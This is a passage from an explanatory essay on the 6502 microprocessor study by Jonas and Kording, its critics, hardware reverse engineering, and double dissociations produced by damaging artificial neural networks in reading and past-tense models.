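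"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied Granger causality to simulated field potentials from five places: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, part of the registers and part of the accumulator. The paper divided each game into 100 stretches of one millisecond and used models that drew on the previous 20 time steps. The results were mixed.

| Reported result | What is true of the chip |
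|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder affects the registers | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | They work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the registers (Pitfall) | It does |

The last result may be partly right. The chip has a path from the accumulator to the registers, but a program uses it only when moving a number in that direction, and Pitfall may rarely have done so during the recording.

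Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, found that the influences between this chip's transistors vary from moment to moment. They disturbed single transistors while a game ran and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. Transistor 452 affected many others at one moment, but few or none at two earlier moments. Transistor 134 affected no others at the moment shown in the paper, even though wires connect it to them.

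Wang and Kording then used the disturbances as ground truth for methods that infer influence from undisturbed activity. They could not use the netlist for this because it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. During Donkey Kong, a simple form of Granger causality ranked a true cause-and-effect pair above an unrelated pair 81 per cent of the time on average. But true pairs are rare. One stretch of the recording contained only about 300 among 36,000 pairs, so even a small percentage of false alarms can outnumber the correct answers.

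Average precision, a stricter score, measures the share of flagged pairs that are true, averaged over looser and tighter cut-offs. Granger causality scored 0.13 out of 1, the same as ordinary correlation, which ignores which signal came first. Wang and Kording trained a neural network on known causes and effects in one half of the chip, and it scored 0.48 on the other half. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated 6502 among the datasets for evaluating such methods.

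Seol incorrectly says that the original Granger analysis mapped information flow between transistors "yet never recovered the chip's actual functional blocks", such as the arithmetic logic unit. Jonas and Kording applied the method to whole regions, which they chose from subcircuits they already knew. The analysis could only find links between these regions, so it could not test whether the method would recover the functional blocks. Neuroscientists usually have to choose regions by anatomy, without knowing whether they match the functional parts, so the errors in the table occurred under unusually favourable conditions.

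### Six patterns for the whole chip

For the last analysis, Jonas and Kording used all 3,510 transistors at once. A recording of that size is hard to interpret directly, so they looked for a few patterns that could account for most of it. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table of activity *X* by the product of two smaller tables, *W* and *H*, which contain no negative numbers. The algorithm chooses *W* and *H* to minimise

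‖*WH* − *X*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the approximation and the data. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, or components. *W* gives the weight of each transistor in each component, and *H* gives the strength of each component at each moment. For 100,000 time steps of Space Invaders, this replaced 351 million numbers with about 620,000.

They compared the six components with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the clock signal, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal. The algorithm had no information about these signals, so this is a success, and probably the best result from any of the recordings of activity.

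However, someone unfamiliar with the chip would have had six fluctuating lines and no list of 25 signals to compare them with. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand, because it gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the comparisons that were easiest to interpret. Lindsay warns about this situation, in which people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it. Finding a clock also does little to explain what the chip does with its data between ticks.

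Jonas and Kording gave several reasons why the components were not more revealing. The chip was only starting games, so many of its functions hardly appeared in the data. The method also adds patterns, while transistors combine signals in ways that addition can't capture. For example, a gate that switches on only when both inputs are on does not output their sum. Finally, the chip is organised as a hierarchy, with transistors inside gates and gates inside adders, but the method returns a flat list.

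### False, uninformative and missing results

Few of the results were themselves false. The clearest errors were in the Granger causality results, which included communication between two independent parts of the decoder but not the accumulator's influence on the registers. The lesion counts and tuning curves were accurate, and would mislead only an investigator who concluded that a transistor's purpose is to run Donkey Kong or that it represents brightness. Inferring criticality from the field potentials would be a similar mistake.

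Other results were true but uninformative. The spike words, regional rhythms, clock and read-write signal would hardly help an investigator explain how the chip adds 47 and 38. The wiring clusters were more useful because inverters and storage elements are part of that explanation, though most of it would still be missing.

The omissions were more serious than the errors. No analysis revealed an adder, an instruction or the fetch-and-decode cycle. This is partly because a lesion study produces a list of necessary parts, a tuning analysis produces curves and Granger causality produces arrows between regions, and none of these is a procedure that a machine could follow.

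Jonas and Kording proposed experiments that isolate one computation, and analysis methods that look for hierarchy or combine data from several processors. In his slides, Kording suggested improvements to most of the methods, but for field potentials and Granger causality he wrote only "No idea!" Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have been a better theory. An investigator who knew that microprocessors contain adders could have searched for one.

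## What the chip result shows about brains

Drawing a conclusion about brains from the 6502 study requires two premises. Standard neuroscience methods must have failed to explain the chip, and the chip must be no harder to analyse than a brain in the respects that matter to those methods. If both are true, we have little reason to trust the methods to explain a brain.

Jonas and Kording drew this conclusion cautiously, writing that current methods "may fall short" of meaningful understanding and warning against generalising from processors to brains. But they thought nobody could dismiss the failure just because brains are different, and they saw little reason to expect any of the methods to do better on a brain. The Economist was blunter and called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover, according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?*, a blog post about the study.

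The chip seems no harder to analyse than a human brain, because it is much simpler. It has one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons. A test system also has to suit the methods, so many critics of the study have looked for features of chips that would defeat methods that work on brains.

### Did the methods get a fair trial?

Other critics doubt that the methods failed on the chip. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on naive use of the methods. They mostly ran the analyses separately and did not follow up a result with a new experiment, as a working laboratory would. For instance, after finding a component that tracks the clock, an investigator could line up all the recordings with the clock and look at what happens between ticks.

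Jonas and Kording answer that graduate students learn these methods in their courses, and they accept that newer methods might reveal more. That is a good answer to whether the textbook methods are enough by themselves, but it leaves open how far a group of skilled experimenters would get by combining them over several years.

The tasks were also limited, since the recordings covered three games starting up with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording compare the games to an animal's natural behaviour. They point out that even a simple laboratory task engages attention, several senses and much else, so a brain may compute a wider range of things during such a task than the chip does during a game. They add that simpler programs might have separated the chip's operations, but that neuroscientists can't program an animal.

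This last reply is only partly right. Experimenters can't load a program into a monkey's brain, but they can compare two tasks that differ in one step, such as pressing a button immediately and pressing it after a delay. The equivalent on the chip would be two programs that are identical except that one adds a pair of numbers where the other copies them. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in too many ways for that kind of comparison.

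A post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns makes the more basic complaint that the tasks are too specific. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so an investigator should look for deficits in its general abilities. The post compares breaking a transistor to see whether Donkey Kong still runs to injuring someone's brain to see whether they can still play the game. The blogger suspects that about half of such brain injuries might leave the person unable to play any video game and many others would make no difference, much as on the chip.

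Suppose an investigator damaged one transistor at a time and, each time, ran a short test program for every instruction. Damage to the adder would disrupt every instruction that adds, including some that don't look like arithmetic, because the chip also adds to compute the address of an item in a list. Damage to register Y would disrupt only the instructions that use Y. The investigator would learn much more about the chip's design from the resulting table of faults than from a list of games that failed to start.

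However, making this table requires a list of instructions, and nobody has one for the brain. In the discussion below the post, the blogger asks what counts as the brain's basic capabilities and has no definite answer. Researchers even disagree about whether the mind divides into distinct capacities. The chip results were probably worse than they needed to be, but the proposed improvement relies on knowledge that neuroscientists don't have.

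### Hardware that is independent of its software

Donkey Kong came out in 1981, six years after the 6502 went on sale, so the chip's designers could not have intended any transistor for that game. Everything specific to the game is in a program stored outside the processor, and the same transistors run Pitfall with a different program.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, uses the term "abstraction segregation" for the way engineers separate hardware from software. They fix an interface, here the chip's instruction set, and then design the transistors below it and the games above it largely independently. Another manufacturer could build a chip with quite different circuits that obeys the same instructions, and the games would still run. As a result, what a transistor does is only indirectly related to what appears on the screen.

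Brains have no such interface. Learning adjusts the connections between the same cells that produce the behaviour, and it does so gradually because the animal has to keep functioning throughout. The essay says that "learning does not refactor", using the programmers' word for reorganising a program's insides without changing what it does. Training an artificial network is similar, since it repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the output. The essay suggests that this process ties the activity of the parts more closely to things in the world.

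A good deal of evidence indicates that activity in brains and trained networks is easier to interpret than activity in a chip. Some human neurons respond to pictures of one actress, Jennifer Aniston. Surgeons can evoke vivid experiences by passing small currents through the brain, and experimenters can erase specific memories in animals. In language models, researchers find units that respond to recognisable features, and they can change the model's output predictably by turning those units up or down.

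SelfAwarePatterns reaches a similar view by comparing the speeds of computers and brains. A modern computer can run layers of software because its hardware is roughly a million times faster than a nervous system. An engineer with only slow components would have to build most functions directly into the hardware, so we should expect a brain to have more specialised parts than a processor.

A commenter on the post gives the example of a general-purpose processor running a neural network that recognises cats. The processor simulates the artificial neurons one after another on the same circuits, so a broken transistor could affect all of them. The equivalent in an animal would be removing a gene from every neuron. Interpretability researchers avoid this problem by disabling units of the network, not parts of the computer that runs it.

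Tuned cells are not enough to support this objection, because Jonas and Kording also found tuned transistors. Steering is better evidence, because if turning up a unit reliably produces the expected change in behaviour, its activity is probably more than a by-product. Jonas and Kording did not try to brighten the screen by switching on the transistors that seemed tuned to bright pixels. From what engineers know of the chip, this would probably have done nothing useful or crashed the game.

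According to SelfAwarePatterns, Jonas has replied that we can't be sure the brain lacks a large software layer. *Testing our tools* (2016), a blog post on the preprint, argues that because the chip, a digital processor, produces brain-like signals, finding such signals in a brain isn't evidence against the brain being a classical computer. That is correct, but the signals aren't evidence that the brain is one either.

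The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns thinks brain injuries are evidence against the brain having a software layer, because damage to a particular region very often removes a particular ability. But this compares damaging a region that contains a huge number of cells with removing a single transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the whole graphics chip might also cause the loss of a specific function.

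The brain may be partly specialised and partly general-purpose. The blogger suggests that recognising shapes belongs to particular regions, while recognising a good investment probably does not. A general-purpose chip could be a reasonable model for abilities like judging investments. Still, the independence of hardware and software seriously weakens the argument from chips to brains, because it gives a specific reason why tuning curves and small lesions might be more informative in a brain than in a chip.

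Seol extends the chip result to AI, arguing that interpretability researchers map correlations in systems without first having a theory of what the parts do. Seol's examples include activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a network into another and see whether the output changes. Patching intervenes on the network rather than measuring correlations, so the criticism fits it poorly, although patching may share some weaknesses of lesion studies.

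"Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?" raises a more radical possibility, from Robert Epstein, that the brain is not a computer. If Epstein is right, an engineer's account of a processor is the wrong model for explaining the brain. But some of the errors on the chip don't depend on its being a computer. Granger causality linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it could also wrongly link two lakes that fill at different speeds after the same rain.

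### Clocks, spare parts and origins

The 6502 carries out one instruction at a time. The same adder may update a score at one moment and compute a memory address at the next, so its average activity mixes these jobs. A brain does far more in parallel, with different cells, so a cell's average activity could be a better guide to its job.

A clock also spreads the effects of a disturbance. Wang and Kording attribute the wide influence of transistor 452 to its effect on another transistor connected to the clock wiring. Jonas and Kording point out that brains also have prominent rhythms, which may act as clock signals, but no known rhythm controls every cell in a brain as strictly as the clock controls the registers of a 6502.

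The chip's lack of spare parts makes lesion studies easier in one way and harder in another. In a brain, other regions can take over from a damaged one and hide its importance, as happened with the two hemispheres of the mice described earlier. A chip has no such ability to adapt, so a lesion should reveal whatever a transistor contributes. But a system without backups also tends to stop completely. For many transistors, the only result was that no game started, and a broken clock and a broken adder can both cause that. A damaged brain often keeps working with a partial deficit, and the pattern of lost and surviving abilities can be a clue. (Some small nervous systems are more like the chip. Jonas and Kording mention the H1 neuron of the fly, whose loss can markedly change the animal's behaviour.)

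A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, while brains evolved. In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, Elber-Dorozko shows how a system's origin can affect what we infer from it. The fruit fly has a ring-shaped brain structure, the ellipsoid body, in which one patch of cells is active at a time, and this activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Mice also have cells that track the direction of the head, but these are scattered among other cells, and a ring appears only when researchers statistically analyse the activity of the whole population.

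Neural activity tracks direction in both animals, but the case that it represents direction is more convincing in the fly. It is hard to see why the fly's orderly ring would exist unless evolution had shaped it to represent direction. In the mouse, the tracking could be a side effect of something else the cells do. Elber-Dorozko concludes that neuroscientists should pay more attention to anatomy, development and gene expression, which provide evidence about how a structure came to exist.

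This reasoning also works on a chip. An investigator who saw eight adjacent, nearly identical strips of circuitry could infer that the machine handles eight of something at a time, because such order is unlikely to arise by accident. So the chip isn't a bad test just because it was designed and brains evolved, but the difference suggests that some of the best clues were in the layout.

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko also considers the choice of behaviour to study. She imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time and tries to explain it as a device for producing heat. The bulb does produce heat, but its glass and thin wires make sense only as a way to produce light. Similarly, people can play chess although their brains did not evolve for it. Running Donkey Kong on the 6502 is roughly analogous to playing chess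 with a brain, so a neuroscientist studying how the brain plays chess could face similar difficulties.

### What counts as understanding

The methods might still be useful even if they would explain a brain about as poorly as they explained the chip. SelfAwarePatterns treats understanding as a reduction in uncertainty, so an imprecise and incomplete account is better than none. Later discoveries are unlikely to overturn its broad outline, for example that the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, is involved in vision.

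Jonas and Kording think that knowing where a function is located is only a very early step towards understanding. They and the blogger disagree mostly about the word "understanding", and how useful a location is depends on what someone wants to do with it. A surgeon removing a tumour wants to know which areas to avoid. Gurushankar and Grover describe a harder case, the use of implanted electrodes to treat disorders such as addiction and depression. A map of functions helps doctors decide where to put the electrodes, but not when to activate them or what effect they should have on the circuit.

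Jonas and Kording also set a demanding standard, the textbook account of the chip, which students learn from teachers rather than by recording from transistors. The account is fairly coarse, though, and neuroscientists do hope to explain how circuits of cells compute, so matching it seems a reasonable goal but a poor threshold for success. A graded test could have counted how many of the chip's modules each method located, and how many of their input-output relationships it described correctly.

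"Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?" uses a graded standard of this kind. Neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing them, but they can't yet follow the whole process from starting conditions to outcome, as we can when a key starts an engine. The essay reaches the same conclusion about language models.

Even if brains are easier to interpret than chips, a tuning curve, a rhythm or a power law does not by itself show what a part is for. The broader claim that the methods cannot lead to an understanding of a brain depends on the chip being a fair comparison, which it may not be for tuning curves and lesions.

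### Recovering a design from its netlist

In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) interpret the study as showing a failure of strategy more than of particular methods. They write that inferring the algorithm is "either impossible or extraordinarily difficult or subject to chance", even with a full description of the hardware. They think researchers need a hypothesis about function before they look at the parts. For instance, some neurons in the barn owl's brain receive signals through fibres whose lengths vary systematically. Hardly anyone would have measured these lengths so carefully without already wondering how owls locate sounds in the dark.

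Yet some engineers work out designs from hardware for a living, to detect copied designs or hidden malicious circuits. Other people do it to steal designs. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) surveys the methods. The analyst starts with a netlist of logic gates that has no names, marked modules or hierarchy. According to Fyrbiak and colleagues, reverse engineering always succeeds given enough resources, and the open question is how much time and money it takes.

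To obtain the gates, the analyst first photographs the layers of the chip. The designers of a modern chip usually build it from a library of standard cells, each of which performs a small function. The analyst works out the function of each cell once, and software then finds the other copies in the images. (The 6502's designers drew its circuits by hand, so there an analyst would have to recognise the gates from the transistors.)

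The analyst can then group wires and storage elements into words, which are sets of digits that make up one number. In the 6502, for example, the accumulator's eight storage elements load a new number together when a control signal arrives. So eight similar circuits that respond to the same control signal probably form a register.

Other storage elements keep track of what the chip should do next. Together with the gates that update them, they form a state machine, a circuit that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Suppose an analyst finds two storage elements, *A* and *B*, and reads from the gates that at each tick

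*A*(next) = not *A*

*B*(next) = *A* xor *B*

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. If the analyst starts with both at 0 and writes *B* before *A*, the rules give 00, 01, 10, 11 and then 00 again. The circuit counts from zero to three and starts over. Software can extract rules like these from a much larger netlist, and other software separates the storage elements that control the chip from those that hold data.

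To identify the remaining circuits, the analyst compares them with known modules. In a one-bit adder, one output is on when an odd number of the three inputs are on, and the other is on when at least two are. Any circuit that behaves this way in all eight cases adds one-bit numbers, whatever gates it contains. Larger modules are harder to identify because the analyst doesn't know which wire corresponds to which input. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has 16 inputs, which can be matched to 16 wires in about 21 trillion ways. Template-based methods avoid trying them all, and grouping the wires into words first also rules out most of them.

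Some reverse engineers also use recordings of activity. They simulate the circuit, search the signals for familiar patterns, and then use model checking, in which a computer tests whether a stated rule about the circuit can ever fail. A pattern in the recording is therefore only a suggestion, which they can confirm or refute using the netlist. In the 6502 study, by contrast, the analysis ended with the patterns.

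These successes show that Poeppel and Adolfi are too pessimistic about hardware in general, but they also support the view that hypotheses are essential. Reverse engineers already know that the signals are binary, that clocked elements store digits, and that designers use adders, counters and registers. They also know exactly what each gate does. Jonas and Kording point out that even a perfect map of a brain's connections would not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists also have no catalogue of standard neural modules to search for.

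The worm *C. elegans* shows the effect of this gap. Neuroscientists have the wiring diagram of its entire nervous system. Poeppel and Adolfi quote the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said in 2012 that the diagram had provided a basis for many elegant experiments but "by itself has not explained anything".

Prior knowledge can also come from solved examples. Wang and Kording trained their neural network on known causes and effects from Donkey Kong alone, but it did about as well on the other games. Its average precision was 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for Granger causality. After separate training on simulated brain-imaging data, the network also outperformed standard methods on most of the simulations they tried, but it did poorly on some that behaved very differently from its training examples.

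Even on the chip, the method identified pairs of transistors, not adders or registers. To get the training examples, Wang and Kording divided a recording into 320 short stretches and, in each one, disturbed every transistor with a distinct pattern of activity. To train such a method on real brains, neuroscientists would need a comparable set of known causes and effects from similar tissue.

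## Double dissociations in damaged networks without modules

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, but learned little about what a transistor did from which games failed without it. Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage, have a stronger form of this lesion method. They look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability 1 but kept ability 2, and another patient shows the reverse pattern. Many take this as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate modules. Other researchers have tested this inference by damaging artificial neural networks, whose structure they know because they built them.

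### Opposite reading disorders

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a classic pair of patients who had trouble reading aloud after brain damage. KT could read all regular words (those that follow the usual pronunciation rules, like "mint") and all invented words (like "slint"), but only 47 per cent of irregular words (like "pint"). WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

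Two modules would explain this, one that stores the pronunciations of whole words and one that turns letters into sounds by rule. A reader who has lost many of the stored pronunciations has to pronounce "pint" by rule, and makes it rhyme with "mint". A reader who has lost the rules can still look up "pint" but can't pronounce "slint", which has no stored pronunciation.

KT's scores alone would be weak evidence for this, because irregular words might be harder, so that any damage to a single reading system affects them first. But then WB should also have read invented words better than real ones, and WB read real words better. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, called it "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a brain region has a specific function, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

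### One resource and two tasks

Some pairs of opposite deficits are compatible with a single system. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource, such as a pool of nerve cells. As the pool shrinks, scores on task 2 fall steadily, while scores on task 1 stay high until much of the pool is gone and then drop sharply. Patient A has lost 30 per cent of the pool and patient B 80 per cent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
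|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 5% | 20% |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B shows the opposite pattern, although both have damage to the same pool. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called patterns like this resource artefacts. Bullinaria calls this a weak double dissociation, because patient A still does better than patient B on both tasks.

In a strong double dissociation, patient A does better than patient B on task 1, and B does better than A on task 2. Different amounts of damage to a single resource cannot produce this pattern if losing more of the resource never improves a score, because the patient with less damage would then do at least as well as the other on both tasks.

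KT and WB seem to pass this stricter test. KT read invented words far better than WB, and WB's score of 90 per cent on real words suggests that WB read irregular words better than KT. But a strong double dissociation rules out only the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource, which damage reduces along a single scale. It does not rule out a system with several parts that all contribute to both tasks.

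### A network that reads through meaning

Two other patients differed in how well they read concrete words, such as "rope", and abstract ones, such as "role". PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract words, while CAV read 36 per cent and 55 per cent. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so this is a strong double dissociation. Someone using the standard reasoning might infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

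In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991), Plaut and Shallice built a network with no such modules. People with deep dyslexia, like the patient PW, can read a word only through its meaning, and sometimes say a related word instead, such as "tree" for "forest". The network therefore converts letters into meaning, then meaning into speech sounds. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut used this approach to question the standard reasoning.

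The network has 32 input units, eight for each letter of a four-letter word. They send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 semantic units, each standing for a feature of meaning, such as being alive or being found in woods. The semantic units exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units. Another 10 intermediate units connect the semantic units to 61 units for speech sounds, which have 10 clean-up units of their own.

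The letters first produce a rough version of the meaning. The loop through the clean-up units then adjusts it over several steps until it matches the meaning of a known word. Each learned meaning is an attractor, a stable pattern towards which nearby patterns move.

Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 semantic features and the abstract words 4.7, because of earlier evidence that people find it easier to say things about what a concrete word refers to. Before any damage, the network read all 40 words correctly.

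Plaut then damaged two sets of connections. According to Davies, removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

The opposite deficits arise because concrete words make more use of the clean-up loop. When damage to the path from the letters degrades the rough meaning, the loop can often restore it for a concrete word, which has many features, but helps less with an abstract word, which has few. When the loop itself is badly damaged, most concrete words lose support they depend on, while many abstract words can still be read through the direct path alone. Plaut and Shallice found that mild damage to the loop did not change the balance between the two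 kinds of word. That may fit CAV, whose reading disorder was severe at first.

Every part of the network helps read both kinds of word. But how well the simulation explains the patients depends on the numbers of features that Plaut and Shallice chose. They asked whether the results were simply due to differences they had built in, and answered "yes, but not simply". The feature counts don't make it obvious that damage in one place would impair concrete words more than abstract ones.

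In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) repeated the experiment with fewer layers. Their letter units connect directly to the semantic units, which connect to one another. They trained 10 networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made 10 copies of each network, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random.

Damage to the connections from the letters usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some copies. Damage among the semantic units almost always hurt concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results of letter damage as a double dissociation from a single site. Their standard is lenient, because a copy counts even if its output is only slightly further from the correct meaning for one kind of word than for the other. The consistent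 effect of semantic damage is better evidence for Plaut's explanation, because it appeared in a network with a different design.

### Why small networks mislead

Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a more conservative conclusion in *Connectionist Modelling* (1995). They agreed that small networks could show dissociations in both directions. In larger networks that spread processing over many units, they found dissociations in only one direction, where damage impaired exceptions to a rule more than regular cases.

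One task was to copy a string of eight binary digits, but to flip each of the last three whenever the first four were all 0 or all 1. For example, 01100101 stays the same, while 00000101 becomes 00000010. The main rule covers 224 of the 256 possible strings, and the exception covers 32.

Regular cases survive damage better because of how networks learn. Bullinaria illustrates this with a network that learns to pronounce words. Training on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", while training on "pint" makes it slightly worse and training on "comb" hardly affects it. Over many rounds, weight changes from words that follow the same pattern add up, while those from conflicting words partly cancel.

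The regular words end up with a larger safety margin. Suppose an output unit should be on, and counts as correct if its total input is above 2.2, which gives an output of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regular word might produce a total of 10 and an irregular word a total of 4. If damage halves both, the regular word still produces 5, but the irregular word produces 2 and fails. Bullinaria and Chater found much the same result whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to them.

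This reasoning assumes that damage reduces the total smoothly, which may not happen in a small network. Bullinaria checks the assumption with a contribution ratio. Each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) contributes its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output unit. For hidden unit *j*,

*C* = *c*ⱼ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

where *c*ⱼ is that unit's contribution and the denominator is the total from all *n* units.

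An output unit's total of 5 can come from 100 hidden units that contribute 0.05 each. The ratio of each contribution to the total is then 0.01, and losing one unit lowers the total only to 4.95. The same total can also come from three hidden units that contribute 12, −9 and 2, with ratios of 2.4, −1.8 and 0.4. Losing the first of these changes the total to −7, and the output unit switches off when it should be on. Losing the unit that contributes −9 raises the total to 14, which leaves this answer correct, though it may make another wrong.

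A unit with such a large ratio acts almost like a module for the answers that depend on it. Damaging two different units can then produce a double dissociation that would disappear in a larger network. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned the same task. Many contributions were much larger than their totals in the 30-unit network, but very few were larger than their totals in the 100-unit network. Bullinaria concluded that avoiding these small-scale artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

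### Common exceptions

Making a network larger does not remove every double dissociation. In 1993 Marchman trained a network to form English past tenses and found that damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, contrary to Bullinaria and Chater's rule. But her network was trained on irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent training has much the same effect as regularity because it also enlarges the safety margin, so Bullinaria argues that frequency explains Marchman's result.

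To see how the two effects interact, Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones, a reversal that can produce a resource artefact.

Removing hidden units and removing connections also affected the two kinds of item at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria obtained a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. This is possible because two kinds of damage can differ in more than severity, so neither damaged network has simply lost more of the same resource.

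Something like this balance exists in real languages. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so most of the surviving ones are common. A neuropsychologist who compares regular with irregular verbs is therefore probably also comparing rare verbs with common ones.

In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced opposite deficits more simply, by interfering with a network before it learned. One version started with 80 per cent of its connections missing. Another had all its connections, but the regular past-tense ending was missing from its training examples 60 per cent of the time, as if a child had not heard the final "d" in "loved".

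| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Missing connections | 75% | 22% |
| Missed endings | 38% | 97% |

With few connections, the network could not easily combine the sounds that identify an irregular verb. With the endings missing, it often lacked evidence of the regular rule. The scores form a strong double dissociation, although a single set of units handles all the verbs. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that the simulation is a realistic model of children with language impairments, who probably mishear parts of irregular verbs too. But it shows that opposite developmental deficits can arise without damage to different modules.

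### What counts as a module

Bullinaria sees no real conflict between Plaut's network and the claim that distributed networks rarely produce double dissociations. Plaut's two lesion sites have different functions, so damaging them unsurprisingly has different effects. On this view, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the sites modules.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" for systems that are innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information. The psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that everyone would be less confused if they described their models and avoided the word.

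Plaut's network has no module for concrete words or for abstract words, but it does have modules in the looser sense of separable components with their own functions. The direct path produces a rough meaning, and the clean-up loop refines it. Someone who saw only the two deficits could correctly infer that the network has more than one functional part. But they would be wrong to name the parts after the words each lesion affected, much as Lazebnik's biologists named radio components after the effects of removing them.

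Chater gives an example from digestion in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse pattern. This is a double dissociation, yet people digest both foods with the same system, apart from some subtle chemical differences. The two allergies reveal those small differences but not the large shared system.

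Chater also describes cases in which every part serves both tasks. Normally a person stands up and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, the person can pick fruit with the left but can hardly write. With injured legs, the person can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The deficits are opposite because the person can compensate for each injury in only one of the two tasks.

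In other cases there are no natural boundaries between parts. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two patients with damage to the visual part of the brain. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse problem. Different cells handle the two positions, but they belong to a continuous map of the visual field, so it would be odd to call them separate modules.

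### Opposite deficits by chance

A double dissociation may also come from two unusual outcomes of the same kind of damage. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of the trained network, each with a random 3 per cent of its connections removed.

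The damage was equally severe each time, but the results varied. For each kind of word, most lesions caused a moderate loss, and a few caused a very small or very large one, so the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Scores on different kinds of word were correlated only loosely, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and damaged regular verbs, while others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that patients who interest neurologists may come from the tails of a similar distribution.

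Some of this variation probably reflects the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got only 20 of them right, so each one lost after damage lowered the score relative to the undamaged network by five percentage points, and a few chance errors could look like a selective deficit.

Davies describes a larger study by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006 that used a stricter test. They made 13,720 random lesions to one network, each removing 1 per cent of the connections. An ability counted as intact if the network kept at least 95 per cent of its original score, and as impaired if it kept no more than half. In 126 cases regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs were impaired, and in one case the reverse was true.

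Chance can therefore produce a double dissociation even by this standard, but one half is much more common than the other. This agrees with Bullinaria and Chater's finding that regular items usually survive longer. A study that reported only the most extreme pair would hide this imbalance.

### Comparing lesions with a network's internal structure

In most of these studies, the researchers knew the network's layout but did not work out what each hidden unit did. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) tried to work this out in *Functional localization and double dissociations*. They removed one hidden unit at a time and compared the resulting errors with what that unit had responded to before the damage.

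They began with Bullinaria and Chater's task of copying binary digits and trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each. On average, a network had about five units whose removal harmed performance on the exceptions more, and about four whose removal harmed performance on the ordinary strings more. Removing any of the other units affected both about equally or had no effect.

In one network the researchers examined closely, the effects of the lesions matched the internal analysis well. Three units responded to the special strings, and removing any of them mainly harmed performance on the exceptions. Ten units each responded to a single digit, and removing nine of these harmed performance more on ordinary strings. Three other units had no structure the researchers could interpret, and removing them caused no substantial deficit.

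The agreement was less complete in a network with nine hidden units that learned to classify logical arguments. Removing one unit caused errors only on arguments containing "if … then", and removing another caused errors only on arguments containing "not both … and". According to the internal analysis, the first unit also responded to "not both … and", so it was less specialised than the errors suggested. Medler and colleagues conclude that anyone who relied on the behaviour alone would have misunderstood the internal structure.

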